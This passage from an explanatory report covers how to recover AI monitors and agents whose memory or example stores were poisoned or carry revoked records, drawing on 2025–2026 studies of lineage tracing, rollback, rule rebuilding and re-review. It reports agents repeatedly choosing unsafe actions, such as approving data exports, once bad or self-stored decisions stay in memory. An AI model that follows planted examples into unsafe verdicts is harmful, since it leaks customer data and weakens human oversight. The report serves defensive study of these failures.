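| cognee | Deleted | 0% | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Could not be tested | – | 6 of 9, but hidden from the application |

The rate of unsafe actions on mem0 was either 0% or 42.1%, depending on a single setting. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts only lowered the combined rate for the two exposed systems from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model read them reduced that rate to zero in 1,620 trials. When the systems worked from ordinary text, the rate fell to 10% on Graphiti but rose to 5% on cognee. It was 45% on Zep, where an application cannot filter out revoked records. None of the five systems recorded every revocation.

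These were agents, not monitors, but deciding whether to approve an export is similar to a monitor's job. An operator who revokes an example should therefore find a case that used to retrieve it and confirm that the example no longer appears.

The filter stopped working once agents' own decisions were stored. In runs where the first agent had acted unsafely on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues saved its decision as a new record. Later agents then acted unsafely 72% to 83% of the time, even with the filter on, because the new record carried no revocation mark. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal process, the rate was 8% to 13%, mainly because Graphiti discarded most of the decisions. A monitor that stores every verdict as a label is more like the setup where the researchers saved the decision directly.

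### Lineage, rollback and rebuilding

A lineage record lists the items that contributed to each derived item. For a rule, these are the cases the model read when writing it. For a stored verdict, they are the examples in the prompt. Following the links forward from a bad item finds its descendants. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if all the descendants are deleted too. When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary linked to a deleted message, the models recovered none of the deleted codes, but the lineage records in that test were complete. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that systems lose these links when they condense memories without recording the sources.

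Tracing lineage can also flag too many verdicts. If a planted example reached the prompt for 20 stored verdicts, and each of those reached the prompt for 20 more, it has up to 420 descendants after two generations. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) handles this by withdrawing all the descendants at once and restoring only those that pass a check. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) includes a policy that takes less work, which recreates the direct descendants and continues to later generations only where the result changes. An operator who uses this policy should remove all the known bad items together, because A and B would otherwise mask each other's effects again.

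Rebuilding means discarding the affected rules and writing new ones from the remaining cases. In LiSA, adjusting a count may be enough to disable a rule. If one of five supporting reports proves false, removing it from the count lowers the rule's score to just below the threshold for entering the prompt. But the rule's wording may still reflect the false report, so another honest report could bring the bad wording back. The model should write the new rules in one pass, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that repeated updates made lessons worse.

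Rollback replaces the whole store with an earlier snapshot. It needs no lineage, but it erases every honest change made since. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested 300 tasks in which software had to undo one change to an agent's set-up and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot never succeeded. Restoring only the parts that the bad change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change affected a different part, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part. Removing a separate example from a store resembles the case with different parts, while correcting a rule merged from many reports resembles the case with a shared part.

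*Ancora* (2025), a recovery system for hacked web applications, restores a clean snapshot, then replays the legitimate operations from the logs. An example store could do the same with its log of admitted items, though deciding which labels were legitimate is harder than spotting a hacker's database commands.

| Repair | What it loses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad item | One example | Copies, rules and later labels |
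| Delete all descendants | Sound rules and labels that drew on the bad item | Descendants with no lineage record |
| Rebuild the rules | Wording that reviewers had approved | Bad cases that nobody has found |
| Roll back | Every correction and revocation since the snapshot | Items planted before the snapshot |
| Roll back and replay | Time, and any honest item the operator wrongly excludes | Bad items that look legitimate in the log |

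The snapshot has to predate the first planted item, which may have entered the store long before the first bad verdict. Rollback can also bring back permissions that someone revoked after the snapshot, so the operator should reapply those revocations before using the restored store.

### The order of work

1. Freeze all writes, and copy the store and its logs.
2. Switch the monitor to a staff-written set of examples, or run it with none.
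3. Trace the bad verdicts to their examples.
4. Remove those examples and their descendants.
5. Re-examine the verdicts since the first bad item entered the store.
6. Retest the repaired store with the four-condition test.
7. Reopen the store to writes.

Tan and colleagues freeze the example store first because a monitor that stores its own verdicts would otherwise keep adding examples descended from the bad ones during the investigation. They also rank every suspect example before deleting any, since each deletion would change the results of later reruns.

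Switching off the store can let through more harm than the planted examples did. Choi and colleagues' small monitor missed four times as many harmful requests with an empty memory as with a full one. A staff-written set of examples is a safer fallback if one exists and nobody has traced a bad verdict to it. Otherwise, the operator can hold the most serious actions for a person to approve.

Re-examining old verdicts takes the most work. If a bad example appeared in 200 prompts a day for 30 days, it may have affected 6,000 verdicts. The software can rerun those cases on the repaired store, so staff only have to review the cases whose verdicts change. If 5% change, that is 300 cases. Some wrong refusals are easy to reverse, but the firm can't recall a wrongly allowed email containing customer records and may have to notify the people concerned.

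The reviewers should not consult the old store. In another test by Shen and colleagues, a second agent used the same store as the first to answer its own question. In the 354 runs where the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second also chose it 341 times.

A good retest can't prove that the repair is complete. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, which takes only one success, because recovery has to hold everywhere the bad item's influence could resurface. They found little research on repairing items derived from a bad one or on testing a system after it starts learning again. A cautious operator would let only reviewers add items at first, then repeat the test before accepting items from users.

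The operator also has to fix whatever let the bad example in. If the contract register still lists the accountant, another honest reviewer will restore the same false permission after the next complaint.
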